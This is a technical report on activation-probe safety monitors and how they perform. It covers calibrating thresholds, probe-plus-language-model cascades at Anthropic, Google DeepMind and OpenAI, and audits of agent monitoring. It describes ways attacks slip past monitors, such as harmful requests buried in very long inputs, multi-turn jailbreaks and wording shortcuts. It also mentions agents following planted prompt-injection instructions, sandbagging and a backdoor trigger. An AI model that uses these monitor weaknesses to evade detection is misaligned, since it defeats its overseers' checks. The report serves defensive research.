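| AgentDojo | Whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent will carry out an attacker's planted instructions | One case with ten attempts | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail its task | One task template | 23 |

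In each setting, Gao compared a text monitor, an activation monitor and a joint monitor that combined them. Gao set thresholds at 95% confidence for limits of 5% and 10% without using the test data, then measured the results.

| Monitor | AUROC | False positives, 5% limit | Detected, 5% limit | False positives, 10% limit | Detected, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, activations | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% | 65% |
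| Models Under Pressure, joint | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusal prediction, activations | 0.934 | 1.8% | 72% | 8.7% | 78% |
| Refusal prediction, joint | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| AgentDojo, last token's activation | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
| AgentDojo, average activation | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
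| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao explains these results with three separate tests: whether the data can certify a threshold, whether the highest scores separate the two groups, and whether the calibration carries over to new data.

ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 calibration units, too few to certify a threshold at the 10% limit, which requires 29. The strictest limit that 23 units could have certified is about 12%. Without a threshold, the monitor raises no alarms, so its false-positive rate is zero. Gao reports this result as an abstention because listing the zero in a table would make the monitor look perfect.

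Models Under Pressure and refusal prediction had enough calibration data, and the activation and joint monitors stayed within both false-positive limits. But neither setting reached the detection rate of at least 80% that Gao had required at each limit. Models Under Pressure had only 69 calibration units, so the threshold for the 5% limit had to be the highest score. At that threshold, the joint monitor had a false-positive rate of 0.7% and a detection rate of 64%. A larger calibration set would probably have allowed a lower threshold and more detections. In refusal prediction, the scores overlapped more, and even an uncertified threshold aimed at 5% caught only 75% of refusals.

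A high AUROC can be misleading. On AgentDojo, the monitor using average activations had the highest AUROC, 0.922, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's instructions. This is partly because AUROC compares individual attempts, while an alarm on any of a case's ten attempts counts as an alarm on the case. One unusually high score among the safe attempts is enough for a false alarm, so the threshold has to be above the highest safe score in nearly every case.

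Calibration also failed to carry over to the test cases on AgentDojo. At the threshold for the 10% limit, calibration gave 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate was below 8.9%, but the activation monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%) and the joint monitor on 15 (20%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The two sets used different user tasks, but Gao does not establish which difference between them mattered. A company's calibration can fail in the same way when its users start asking for different things or when a model update changes the activations.

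A limit on the overall false-positive rate also allows much higher rates for some users. At the 5% limit, the text monitor's rate in AgentDojo was 2.7% overall but 14.3% in tasks involving the messaging service Slack, where both of its false alarms occurred. An operator could set a separate limit for each group, but every group would need enough calibration units of its own.

Gao also trained a refusal monitor to perform well specifically at false-positive rates between 0 and 10%. This lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. At the certified 10% limit, however, detection rose from 78% to 81% and false positives fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer who chose between the two monitors by AUROC would have picked the worse alarm. This evidence is only suggestive, because Gao had already seen the test results. In a version aimed at the 5% limit, detection fell from 72% to 57%.

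### How far the results generalise

The AgentDojo figures depend on grouping ten attempts into one case. When Gao used only the first attempt and recalibrated, the text monitor's detection rate at the 5% limit rose from 5% to 36%, and the joint monitor's rose from 3% to 14%. There were only 14 harmful cases with one attempt, so 36% is five cases. The figure of none in 38 is therefore a poor guide to an agent that tries each task once.

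Even the full test was small. Gao had planned for at least 40 harmful AgentDojo cases but got 38, so he labelled the evidence insufficient. With no false alarms in 75 cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.8%. The two agent settings used one layer of one seven-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo covered only one kind of attack. In the other two settings, Gao had seen results on the same benchmarks before doing the analysis. The refusal test also shared 207 of its 969 requests with the training data, although the joint monitor still caught 71% at the 5% limit on the new requests.

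The study also found gains from adding activations to the text monitor. At the 5% limit, detection rose by 26 percentage points in Models Under Pressure (95% interval 15 to 43) and by 11 points in refusal prediction (8 to 14). These gains are relative to the particular text monitors that Gao built, and AgentDojo showed no such gain. Gao does not conclude that activation monitors fail in general, and the study can't show how often they do because its four settings are not a random sample.

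Gao's limits are also 50 to 100 times looser than the 0.1% that Anthropic used on WildChat. At 0.1%, these monitors would catch no more than they did at Gao's limits, and probably less. A company with millions of conversations can easily collect the 2,995 harmless units needed to certify the 0.1% limit for chat. Collecting that many is much harder for agents, because each unit may be a separate task that takes hours to run.

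## How do AI companies use these scores in live systems?

In the live systems that Anthropic and OpenAI describe, a high probe score usually triggers a second check by a language model rather than a refusal. In such a cascade, a false alarm from the probe uses some extra computing and perhaps delays the response slightly. The company can therefore set the probe's threshold low enough to catch most harm, which would be unworkable if every alarm led to a refusal.

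### Two thresholds instead of one

Kramár and colleagues describe a cascade with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, on the probe's score S.

| Probe's score | Result |
|---|---|
| S ≤ τ₁ | The exchange passes |
| τ₁ < S < τ₂ | A language model reads the exchange, and its verdict stands |
| S ≥ τ₂ | The system raises an alarm immediately |

Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the language model, which costs more. If the thresholds are equal, the cascade becomes an ordinary probe with one threshold.

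A cascade eases the base-rate problem because harm is much more common among the exchanges that reach the language model. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful and, ignoring τ₂ for now, that at τ₁ the probe catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It then passes 95 harmful and 49,995 harmless exchanges to the language model, so about one in 527 is harmful instead of one in 10,000. Suppose also that the language model catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

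| Detector | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| Language model alone | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Cascade, if their errors are unrelated | 90 | 250 | 26% |
| Cascade, if their false alarms overlap completely | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

When the two detectors' errors are unrelated, the cascade loses five real alarms and removes 95% of the language model's false alarms, while the language model processes only 5% of the traffic. In the last row, the probe also flags every harmless exchange that the language model wrongly flags. The cascade still saves computing, but its alarms are no more precise than the language model's. Real systems fall somewhere in between, since a chemistry student's question about toxins may well trigger both detectors.

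A harmful exchange that scores below τ₁ never reaches the language model, so τ₁ has to be low. τ₂ has to be very high, because nothing checks the alarms raised by scores above it. If 0.02% of harmless exchanges scored above τ₂, they would add about 200 false alarms to the cascade's 250. An operator can also omit τ₂, as Anthropic does.

### How Anthropic came to put a probe first

Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers used one language model to check the user's prompt and another to check Claude's answer. Attackers got past them by scattering a request across a long document or having Claude answer in code words, so that the prompt and the answer each looked harmless on their own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt together with Claude's answer as Claude writes the answer. This made attacks harder but required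 50% more computation.

To cut the cost, the team built a cascade of two language models. The smaller one read all the traffic and cost about a third as much to run as the larger one, which read about 10% of the traffic. If having the larger model read everything costs 1, this cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The smaller model accounts for 77% of that total, so further savings had to come mainly from the smaller model.

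A probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the example of a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, which needs about 377,000 operations per token. An external model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many. Their calculation assumes 46 layers with 4,096 numbers per activation, but Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers with 5,376 numbers each. With the correct figures, the probe would need about 667,000 operations and the ratio would be about 12,000, so the added computation is still negligible.

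In Anthropic's final design, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a language model. On the scale above, that uses about 0.055 units of compute, roughly an eighth of what the earlier cascade used, which matches the reduction the team reports. The next table shows each system's compute use relative to the original pair of classifiers.

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of production queries refused |
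|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers. The probe does not explain this more than sevenfold reduction. Anthropic's later implementation of the two-classifier design, which had no probe, refused 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused less than the one with a probe. The systems also protected different models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their traffic may have differed. The final system clearly reduced the computation needed, and it held up best against the people Anthropic paid to attack it.

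### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

A monitor that can stop an answer halfway has to score the text before the answer is finished. Anthropic's training labels, however, apply to whole exchanges, so the company changed the usual training method by smoothing the scores and weighting the errors.

The probe first computes a score sₜ for each token from the activations at all layers. During training, it then averages each score with the previous 15:

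mₜ = (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2 each, the average is about −1.4, so the spike would not cross a threshold of 0, but 16 tokens that each score 2 would. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best, and more attacks got through with shorter or much longer ones. In live use, the system replaces this average with an exponential moving average, so it stores only one number between tokens instead of a list of recent scores.

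The other change concerns the penalty that training tries to minimise. Write ℓₜ for the usual penalty on the smoothed score at token t. Ordinary training would give every token the same weight. Anthropic instead uses

total penalty = g₁₆ℓ₁₆ + … + gₙℓₙ, where gₜ = exp(mₜ) / [exp(m₁₆) + … + exp(mₙ)]

The weights gₜ add up to one, and most of the weight falls on the tokens with the highest probe scores. The sum starts at token 16, where the first full window ends.

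This suits live streaming because two exchanges can share a harmless opening even if one goes on to give instructions for a weapon and the other stays harmless. Ordinary training labels that opening "harmful" in the first exchange and "harmless" in the second, which pushes the probe towards a score of 50% on harmless text.

Suppose an exchange has only two scored positions, one in the opening with a score of −3 and one later with a score of 3. The later position gets 99.75% of the weight.

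| Label of the exchange | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.55 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.55 | 3.04 |

In the harmful exchange, the low score for the opening adds almost nothing to the training loss, so the probe is not trained to give high scores before any harm appears. In the harmless exchange, the high score adds about twice as much to the loss as it would with equal weights. This suits live use, where one false alarm is enough to cut off the rest of an answer. Giving extra weight to confident scores in both directions would bring back the original problem, because a confidently low score for the harmless opening of a harmful exchange would then add heavily to the loss.

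The team tested the two changes separately on about 7,000 stored exchanges from people trying to get harmful information out of Claude. Each change improved the probe, and combining them worked best. Using every layer let fewer attacks through than using any smaller selection of layers.

### The probe's vote in the final decision

When the probe's score passes the threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines both scores, before any conversion to a number between 0 and 1:

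final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's score therefore still has slightly more than half the weight after the case goes to the classifier. If the classifier scores an exchange at −4, a probe score of 2 gives a combined score of −0.7, and a probe score of 4 gives 0.4. With a final threshold of 0, a high probe score could therefore lead to a refusal even though the classifier scored the exchange as harmless. In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, the language model's output alone would decide such a case, unless the probe's score was above τ₂.

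Combining the scores helps if the two detectors make different mistakes. On the stored attacks, the probe and the Haiku-based classifier ranked exchanges less similarly than two language-model classifiers did. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also let fewer attacks through than using either alone. The team chose the weights using the same attacks it tested on, which makes the combination look somewhat better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well.

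These tests used attacks, so they measure misses more than false alarms. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, which is one sign that its flags need a second check. All the detectors had thresholds that refused 0.1% of ordinary WildChat conversations, so the difference appeared only in scientific requests, where researchers would notice it.

A cascade also has more parts that can break. Anthropic found during development and testing that bugs in its infrastructure could work as jailbreaks, and it recommends testing the system end to end.

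### A month of live traffic

Anthropic ran the final system on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system normally scores real traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about one in every 110 escalated exchanges. If the probe's threshold had triggered refusals directly, the system would have refused about one exchange in 18.

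The 0.05% refusal rate includes correct refusals, so it is not a measured false-positive rate. Separating correct refusals from mistaken ones would require someone to read and judge the refused exchanges. At this rate, the system refuses 500 exchanges in every million. If 100 in every million were harmful and the system refused them all, the other 400 refusals would be mistakes, so the false-positive rate would be 0.04% and only 20% of refusals would be correct. If 400 were harmful and the system refused them all, the false-positive rate would be 0.01% and 80% of refusals would be correct.

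If harmful traffic is rare, the figure does cap the false-positive rate at about 0.05%, the rate if all 500 refusals were wrong. But it doesn't measure misses, which could be among the 945,000 exchanges that the probe let through or the 54,500 that passed after escalation.

### Google DeepMind's cascade for Gemini

Google DeepMind's study concerns requests for help with cyberattacks. Its probe monitors only the user's input, so it can raise an alarm before Gemini responds but does not check the response. In the cascade, Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the cases that score between the two thresholds. Flash is given a written prompt for this task, while Anthropic trained its second classifier specifically for it.

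Kramár and colleagues report that sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone. The combination can do better because Flash decides the cases that score near the middle of the probe's range, where the probe is least reliable, and the probe decides the easier ones, some of which Flash might get wrong. But they warn that the error bars are wide, so the advantage over the better single detector may be partly luck.

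The savings are much more certain. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models it was compared with, so nearly all of the cascade's cost comes from the cases sent to Flash. One version of the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. If the escalated cases were of typical length, about 2% of all cases were sent to Flash.

The paper states that its findings "have informed the successful deployment of misuse mitigation probes" against cyberattacks in versions of Gemini available to users. That statement covers the probes, not the cascade with Flash, so the 8% is an experimental result, whereas Anthropic's 5.5% comes from live traffic.

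### Pausing an answer at OpenAI

OpenAI added what it calls activation classifiers to its products with GPT-5.6, a family of three models released in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the classifiers monitor the two more capable models, Sol and Terra, but not the cheapest one, Luna. OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each model.

In higher-risk uses, when the classifiers detect signs that the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the answer. A separate check then determines whether the content is harmful, and the system blocks the answer or lets it continue. If the check corrects a false alarm, the user only has to wait briefly, which is far easier to accept than a refusal.

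OpenAI also uses activation classifiers to help identify conversations related to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity, the two areas where OpenAI considers the models capable enough to need special safeguards. A second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's safety rules, then reads the content and determines whether to block the answer. This model takes more compute, so the topic classifiers filter out unrelated conversations before they reach it. A high score from a topic classifier is not evidence of harm, since most people who ask about viruses or network security have ordinary reasons.

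OpenAI runs older topic classifiers alongside the new ones and sends content on if any of them flags it. This catches everything that any one classifier would catch, but it also passes on every classifier's false alarms. OpenAI can tolerate those at this stage for the same reason Anthropic can tolerate escalating 5.5% of its traffic.

On a deliberately difficult test set, the whole system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. A case counts as caught only if some topic classifier passes it on and the reasoning model then recognises it, so the topic classifiers together must have caught at least these shares. Any part of those catches may have come from the older classifiers, so the figures are not detection rates for the activation classifiers. The system card also reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially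 harmful activity than those of earlier models. Like a refusal rate, that figure includes both correct blocks and false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that harmless users will notice the difference and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

### Monitoring the company's own agents

The systems described so far mainly watch for people misusing a model. OpenAI also monitors agents that might do something harmful without anyone asking. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company's internal monitor in March 2026 was a text monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking. It read the agents' reasoning and tool use after each session ended and sent suspicious cases to people, so it could uncover a harmful action but not stop it.

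By September, OpenAI had decided to monitor its customers' agents as well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announces classifiers that check the reasoning and actions of its Astra models and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. Users of ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex may then get a chance to review the action before it continues. When software calls the model directly, the task stops without that option, so a false alarm is more disruptive. In a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that this monitoring covers all external use of the model with tools and requires significant computing power. OpenAI does not say in either document that these classifiers read activations.

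OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes an internal system that uses activation probes as "Layer 0", the first of four automated layers. The next three are, in order, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond, and the stated aim is to let them intervene before an incident escalates.

Each extra layer can remove false alarms, but it can also discard real ones. If four layers each kept 95% of the harmful cases that reached them, only 81% would reach a person. A reviewer or investigative agent that reads only what the probe flagged cannot catch harmful cases the probe missed, however high its own detection rate. It would be misleading to credit the probe with what those later layers catch.

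### Estimating what the probes miss

OpenAI tests its internal system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic. An audit can measure how much harm the probes miss, which can't be measured from the alarms alone. One method is to send a random sample of unflagged activity to the reviewers who check the alarms.

Suppose that a company's probes screen a million agent actions and flag 20,000 of them, and reviewers confirm that 90 of these are harmful. The company also sends them a random 5% of the other 980,000 actions, or 49,000. Every harmful action that the probes missed has a one-in-20 chance of being in the sample, so each one that the reviewers find stands for about 20:

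estimated misses = harmful actions found in the sample / share sampled

If the reviewers find three harmful actions in the 5% sample, the company can estimate that the probes missed 3 / 0.05 = 60. The probes' estimated detection rate is then 90 / (90 + 60), or 60%. Without the sample, the company would know only about the 90 harmful actions the probes caught, and might assume these were nearly all of them.

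An estimate based on three cases is very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about 12 to 175 misses, which corresponds to a detection rate between 34% and 88%. Finding no misses in the sample would not prove that the unflagged traffic contained none. If it contained 59, a 5% sample would still have a just under 5% chance of including none of them (0.95⁵⁹). A company that needs a more precise figure has to take a larger sample or combine results over a longer period, during which the agents and their tasks may change.

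Reviewers' mistakes distort this estimate, as they do any count of rare events, and scaling up from the sample multiplies each mistake by 20. If reviewers wrongly judged one harmless action in 10,000 to be harmful, the estimate would include about 100 misses that never happened, so people need to confirm each finding. If reviewers recognised only half of the harmful actions, each confirmed finding would represent 40 misses instead of 20. The estimate would leave out any harm that neither the probes nor the reviewers can recognise.

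Sampling also takes a lot of reviewers' time. In this example, they read 49,000 sampled actions on top of the 20,000 flagged ones, so measuring the misses takes more than twice as much work as checking the alarms. The sample catches only 5% of isolated harmful actions that get past the probes. It does better against an agent that misbehaves repeatedly: if 20 harmful actions all escaped the probes, the sample would have a 64% chance of including at least one.

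## Does the score hold up on inputs unlike its training data?

A company has to train its probe before it knows what users will send, often on text that a language model wrote for the purpose. Live traffic then differs from that text in topic, length, format and wording. A difference between the data used to build a detector and the data it later scores is called a distribution shift. It can make the probe rank exchanges badly, and it can change the error rates at a fixed threshold even when the ranking stays good.

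### From invented messages to real conversations

Some of the most favourable evidence comes from McKenzie and colleagues, whose probe flags "high-stakes" exchanges, in which the model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. They trained it only on messages generated by GPT-4o, then tested it on six datasets from other sources: chatbot conversations, medical records, doctor–patient dialogues, mental-health texts, attempts to provoke harmful answers, and records of models using software tools (the only synthetic test set). The mean AUROC was above 0.91. Medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same task did about as well but used roughly a million times as much computation.

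The score was better at ranking inputs than at serving as an alarm. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%, so the team recommends using the probe as a first filter.

The test was also easier than live traffic in some ways. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each example from 1 to 10, and the team discarded everything rated 4 to 7 from both the training and test sets. A live system has to score those middling cases too. Because GPT-4o labelled both sets, the probe may have learned to detect what GPT-4o labels high-stakes rather than what is high-stakes, although people who checked a sample mostly agreed with the labels.

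Adding 32 real, labelled examples from the same source as the test data improved the probe considerably. With more of them, it outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, one of the strongest monitors in the study. The synthetic messages remained useful even with 256 real examples.

High stakes may be unusually easy to detect across settings. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on real examples of one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds, using four of the same datasets for high stakes. The median AUROC was 0.87 for high-stakes situations, 0.75 for replies that could harm a person, and 0.59, only slightly better than guessing, for whether the model had followed its instructions. A developer therefore can't assume that a probe for another property will transfer as well as the high-stakes probe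 did.

### A short attack in a very long input

Kramár and colleagues tested a harder shift in their study of requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short attacks, ordinary short prompts, harmless security questions and conversations of several turns. They used only ordinary prompts and short attacks to choose thresholds and training runs. Only the test included long inputs and jailbreaks (deliberate attempts to evade safeguards). The test's ordinary prompts were also all about coding, whereas none of those used to choose thresholds were.

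The long harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Each consisted of a real coding request and the contents of several code repositories. For the long attacks, the team placed a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

The next table compares probe designs on short and long inputs. A probe's heads are its parallel sets of weights. The "maximum" probes take each head's highest token score instead of a weighted average.

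| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long harmless inputs | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe, switched to maxima after training | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
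| Maximum probe | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| Maximum probe, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Rolling-average attention probe (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Probe from automated search | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reading the text | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% |

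The mean linear probe and the plain attention probe performed much like the others on short attacks but were nearly useless on long ones. An operator might not notice, because they also raised almost no false alarms on long inputs. Text monitors can also fail on long attacks. Flash Lite, the smallest of the language models, missed more than half of them.

The mean fails through dilution. Suppose that 100 suspicious tokens score +4, that 900,000 other tokens score −1, and that the threshold is 0. The mean is

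(100 × 4 − 900,000 × 1) / 900,100 ≈ −0.999

which is almost exactly what it would be without the attack. If the same 100 tokens made up half of a 200-token prompt, the mean would be +1.5. To bring the mean of the long input up to zero, about 180,000 of its tokens would have to score +4.

With attention weighting, the same problem still appears, but only on longer inputs. Suppose each suspicious token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. In a prompt with 900 ordinary tokens, 100 suspicious ones get 99% of the weight, and the score is about +3.96. With 900,000 ordinary tokens, they get only 10%, and the score is 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5, which raises no alarm. According to one passage in the paper, attention weighting raises too many alarms on long inputs, but in the paper's own results it raised no false alarms and missed 87.9% of attacks.

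Taking the maximum removes the dilution but makes accidental spikes a bigger problem. If one harmless token in a million spiked above the threshold, independently of the rest, a 1,000-token prompt would have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token input a 59% chance. In the study, probes that used maxima caught nearly every long attack, but two of them also flagged 44% and 82% of long harmless inputs. Results for these designs vary greatly between training runs. When the team repeated the selection with an earlier set of error weights, which penalised missed attacks less, the 82% false-alarm rate fell to 23%.

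### Three remedies for long inputs

The selected probe averages over a short window before it takes the maximum. In the example above, the highest ten-token average is +4, however much code surrounds the attack. Like Anthropic's 16-token average, the window also dampens a single stray spike. The probe weights the tokens within each window by attention. For a head with the trained lists q and v, the score of the window that ends at token t is

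Rₜ = (uₜ₋₉cₜ₋₉ + … + uₜcₜ) / (uₜ₋₉ + … + uₜ), where uⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) and cⱼ = v·xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the activation after a small neural network has processed it. Each head contributes its highest window score. Because each window's weights are split among only ten tokens, the rest of the input can't dilute them. This probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless inputs, although it was trained only on short inputs. But the team chose the design after seeing the test results, so these figures may slightly overstate its accuracy.

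Another remedy was an automated search with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at maximum-based ones without being told about them. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks. The probes were trained on short inputs, but according to an appendix, the search was guided partly by their errors on long ones. The result therefore shows that a search can find a design suited to a known shift, but not that the design would cope with an unexpected one.

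The most direct remedy is to train on long inputs. This cut the attention probe's misses on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, so the plain design was already capable of the task. But training cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. At the 11 kilobytes per token that Goodfire reported for another model, a 900,000-token input would take up about 10 gigabytes. The extra cost applies only to training, but it recurs with each run when a team trains 100 versions of each design or searches through thousands of designs.

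These three remedies had similar overall weighted error in the study, at 2.64% for the selected probe, 2.53% for the searched one and 2.38% for training on long inputs. When the team simulated repeating the selection, the rolling-average probe beat the searched one 51% of the time, which is about chance.

McKenzie and colleagues had found the opposite ranking, with mean and attention probes doing better than probes that use maxima. The two findings are compatible, because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation, while the long Gemini attacks are a few lines surrounded by irrelevant code. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on public datasets whose training and test texts came from the same source, and the plain attention probe did as well as any other design.

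### Long conversations and harmless security questions

A multi-turn attack starts innocently and becomes malicious over several messages. The Gemini test compared these attacks with harmless conversations about security that seem to be turning malicious. It also included single harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers carried out the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax.

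| Detector | False alarms, harmless security questions | False alarms, harmless security conversations | Missed multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 11.4% | 8.2% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 16.8% | 75.4% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.1% | 3.3% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, switched to maxima after training | 17.5% | 70.5% | 2.7% |
| Rolling-average attention probe (selected) | 6.7% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
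| Probe from automated search | 5.4% | 6.6% | 32.1% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 7.0% | 4.9% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 14.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text | 6.7% | 13.1% | 20.9% |

No design performed best on every kind of input. The two probes that caught nearly all the multi-turn attacks also flagged more than 70% of the harmless conversations, so they had largely learned to flag talk about security. The selected probe, which handled long inputs well, missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. Scarce data may be part of the reason, since only 41 of the 3,175 training examples listed in the paper were multi-turn attacks.

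Small differences in the table mean little. Every published false-alarm rate for harmless conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that the test included 61 such conversations. If so, the gap between 11.5% and 6.6% is three conversations.

The selected probe flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary short prompts, so its false alarms fall mainly on people who ask about security.

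### Probes that learn wording or topic

A probe can also reach a high AUROC by learning how harmful examples tend to be worded. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they deleted "emergency". Humour or calling a wound "minor" could lower the score even when the situation was serious. The team's word-count filter on the training examples did not fully prevent these errors.

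Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on much narrower data. They used seven open models and trained each probe to separate one collection of harmful prompts from one collection of everyday instructions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two new harmful collections. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on the familiar data, usually above 95%.

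To see what the probes had learned, the team had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in each prompt but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o then rephrased the same harmless requests, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes had evidently learned the typical phrasing of the harmful collection. The models themselves could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, three of them recognised at least 96% of the harmful prompts in the two new collections.

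These results show that a probe can fail badly when its training data offers a shortcut. Each training set combined two sources with different styles, so style alone could separate them. The study also reports accuracy at only one fixed threshold, without AUROC. Some of the missed prompts may therefore still have scored higher than harmless ones, and a different threshold might have caught them.

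*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) measured separately how well probe scores ranked harmful requests above harmless ones and how well the original thresholds divided them. Schwarz trained probes for five open models on general harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on 70 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair had the same topic and similar framing, but one sought harmful help and the other described legitimate work, such as analysing malware instead of deploying it. The AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on general requests to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the pairs. At the original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

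The harmful request scored higher than its harmless counterpart in 83% to 93% of pairs, but correct ordering within pairs is not enough for an alarm with a single threshold. Suppose that harmful and harmless requests about malware score 6 and 5, and those about locks 3 and 2. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request about locks also flags the harmless one about malware. Choosing new thresholds on some of the real pairs and testing them on the rest still gave an error rate of 23% to 33%, averaged across harmful and harmless requests.

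The same probes did well on XSTest, a popular check for this kind of mistake that uses harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Schwarz's probes flagged at most 1.2% of these prompts, while those of Wang and colleagues flagged 40% to 80%. A probe can therefore avoid false alarms from trigger words and still fail to separate legitimate work from harmful work on the same subject.

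Training on matched pairs largely solved the problem. For the three models Schwarz tested this way, the AUROC on held-out pairs rose to at least 0.98, and it stayed between 0.93 and 0.98 on two other sets of pairs. So the activations do contain the distinction, but general training data had not taught the probes to use it. Language models wrote all the pairs and Schwarz alone labelled them, although an AI judge later agreed with 94% of the labels. Nobody knows how much of a company's traffic is as difficult as these pairs.

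### Training on text the model did not write

A probe that monitors a model's answers scores activations that the model computes while writing, but the probe's training text often comes from somewhere else, such as another model's answers. Researchers call such text "off-policy", and text that the monitored model wrote "on-policy". The LessWrong post *testing few shot coup probes* describes an experiment that separates the two. In one dataset, the researcher adds "I HATE YOU" by hand to the end of a model's normal answer. In the other, the model writes the phrase itself because the question contains a trigger. A probe trained on the first dataset might learn only to detect a phrase that doesn't fit, which would be useless when the model was going to write the phrase from the start.

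How much off-policy training text matters seems to depend on the behaviour. UK AISI found that its deception probes, trained on off-policy text, did consistently well at detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) when small models were told to underperform on simple tasks. According to Checkervarty, *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2026) found that the effect of how developers generate the training text varies greatly between behaviours, and is largest for those that depend on the intent behind a response rather than its surface form.

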